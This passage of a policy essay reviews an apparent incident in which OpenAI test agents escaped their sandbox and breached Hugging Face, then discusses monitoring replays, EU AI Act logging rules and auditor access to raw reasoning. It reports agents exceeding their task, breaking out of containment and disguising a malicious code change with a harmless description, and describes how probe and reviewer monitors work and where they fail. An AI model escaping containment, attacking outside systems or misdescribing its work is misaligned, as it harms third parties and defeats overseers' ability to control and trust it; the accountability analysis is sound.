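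The reasoning was difficult to use because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, which cost roughly 400,000 dollars in API credits. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It often accepted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues did not catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

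They also could not test the motives they had found. OpenAI had shut down the internal research model behind most of the attack, so they could not rerun its agents without, for example, the belief that a grader would read their transcripts. The evidence for the motives is therefore the agents' own accounts, although many agents gave similar accounts and acted consistently with them.

In a related experiment, OpenAI tested how readily models attack systems outside their task. In preliminary results, the rate of attacks fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level when OpenAI gave the models the instructions and surrounding software from its Codex product. This is good evidence that the agents' working conditions mattered, but OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so the experiment doesn't show which made the difference.

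### Replaying the attack through newer monitoring

Business Today reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. In the original incident, more than 30 hours then passed before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

The system uses probes to detect patterns in the model's internal activity and reviewer models to read its reasoning and tool use. Investigating agents can also examine the full transcript before the system alerts a person. Because the system combines these signals, the replay doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed to the alerts. To find out, OpenAI would have to repeat the replay without the reasoning and compare the alerts.

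Broader coverage also matters. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not include every training and testing workload in which models used tools. A monitor with the same abilities might have caught the attack sooner if it had covered the right runs.

OpenAI built the new system after learning what had happened, so it was easier for the system to succeed in a replay. Business Today gives no false-alarm rate for the system. A live case in September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.

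An alert is useful only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual network activity. The staff on call traced it to agents taking ExploitGym and using a message board, but advised there was no need to stop the test.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and allow the provider and the organisation using it to monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require both to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

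None of these articles mentions written reasoning. Pan writes that Article 12 requires logs of inputs, outputs and decision points in enough detail for an independent reconstruction, but Article 12 itself is less specific. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. For other systems, a provider could argue that tool calls and their results are sufficient. A regulator might still expect the reasoning if it is the only record that would reveal a particular risk. In that case, a company that uses a commercial model could store no more than the summary of the reasoning it receives.

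Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but it doesn't require the company to hand over the agent's reasoning.

The refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, because the Act does not list checking expense claims as a high-risk use. That could change if the company also used the agent to evaluate its employees. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the listed uses, and the later one to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

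### Access to raw reasoning

Developers have several reasons to withhold raw reasoning. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it cited competitive advantage and user experience. It also wanted to monitor reasoning that had not been trained for good behaviour, and did not want to show users that unfiltered text. The monitoring argument has some force, because a developer that publishes the reasoning has more incentive to train the model to make it look acceptable. This is a reason to withhold the text from customers in general, but a developer could still share it with a few auditors under confidentiality.

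The Hugging Face investigation was a compromise of this type. Wijk and colleagues could read the raw reasoning, and their private report to OpenAI quoted it more than 100 times. For the public version, OpenAI limited them to thirty quotations to protect its intellectual property, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions about the text.

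A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wants outside investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, by law if necessary. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

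*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* asks developers to routinely give third parties access to the reasoning and publish four indicators. These are how natural the reasoning's language is, how faithful the reasoning is, how well a monitor detects problems, and how much the reasoning helps the monitor. AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra missed more violations when it also read the reasoning, which would count as a negative value for the last indicator. The paper found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported all four indicators. However, each indicator had been reported by at least one of them, which suggests that all four are practical to publish.

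In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo also recommend that developers publish monitorability results in their system cards and that governments prepare ways to verify such information. They think how far governments need to go depends on how much readable reasoning costs developers. If it costs little, voluntary agreements may be enough, but if a less readable design is much cheaper, companies may fear losing business to competitors that adopt it. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that, for the sake of accountability, developers should not make models more capable in ways that make them harder for people to scrutinise.

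Access to the text can also come with limits on how outsiders analyse it. OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models, which AISI said weakened its evaluations. Wijk and colleagues also used an OpenAI model for their analysis, so shared blind spots could have affected their findings too. An agreement on outside access should therefore specify which tools auditors may use as well as which records they may read.
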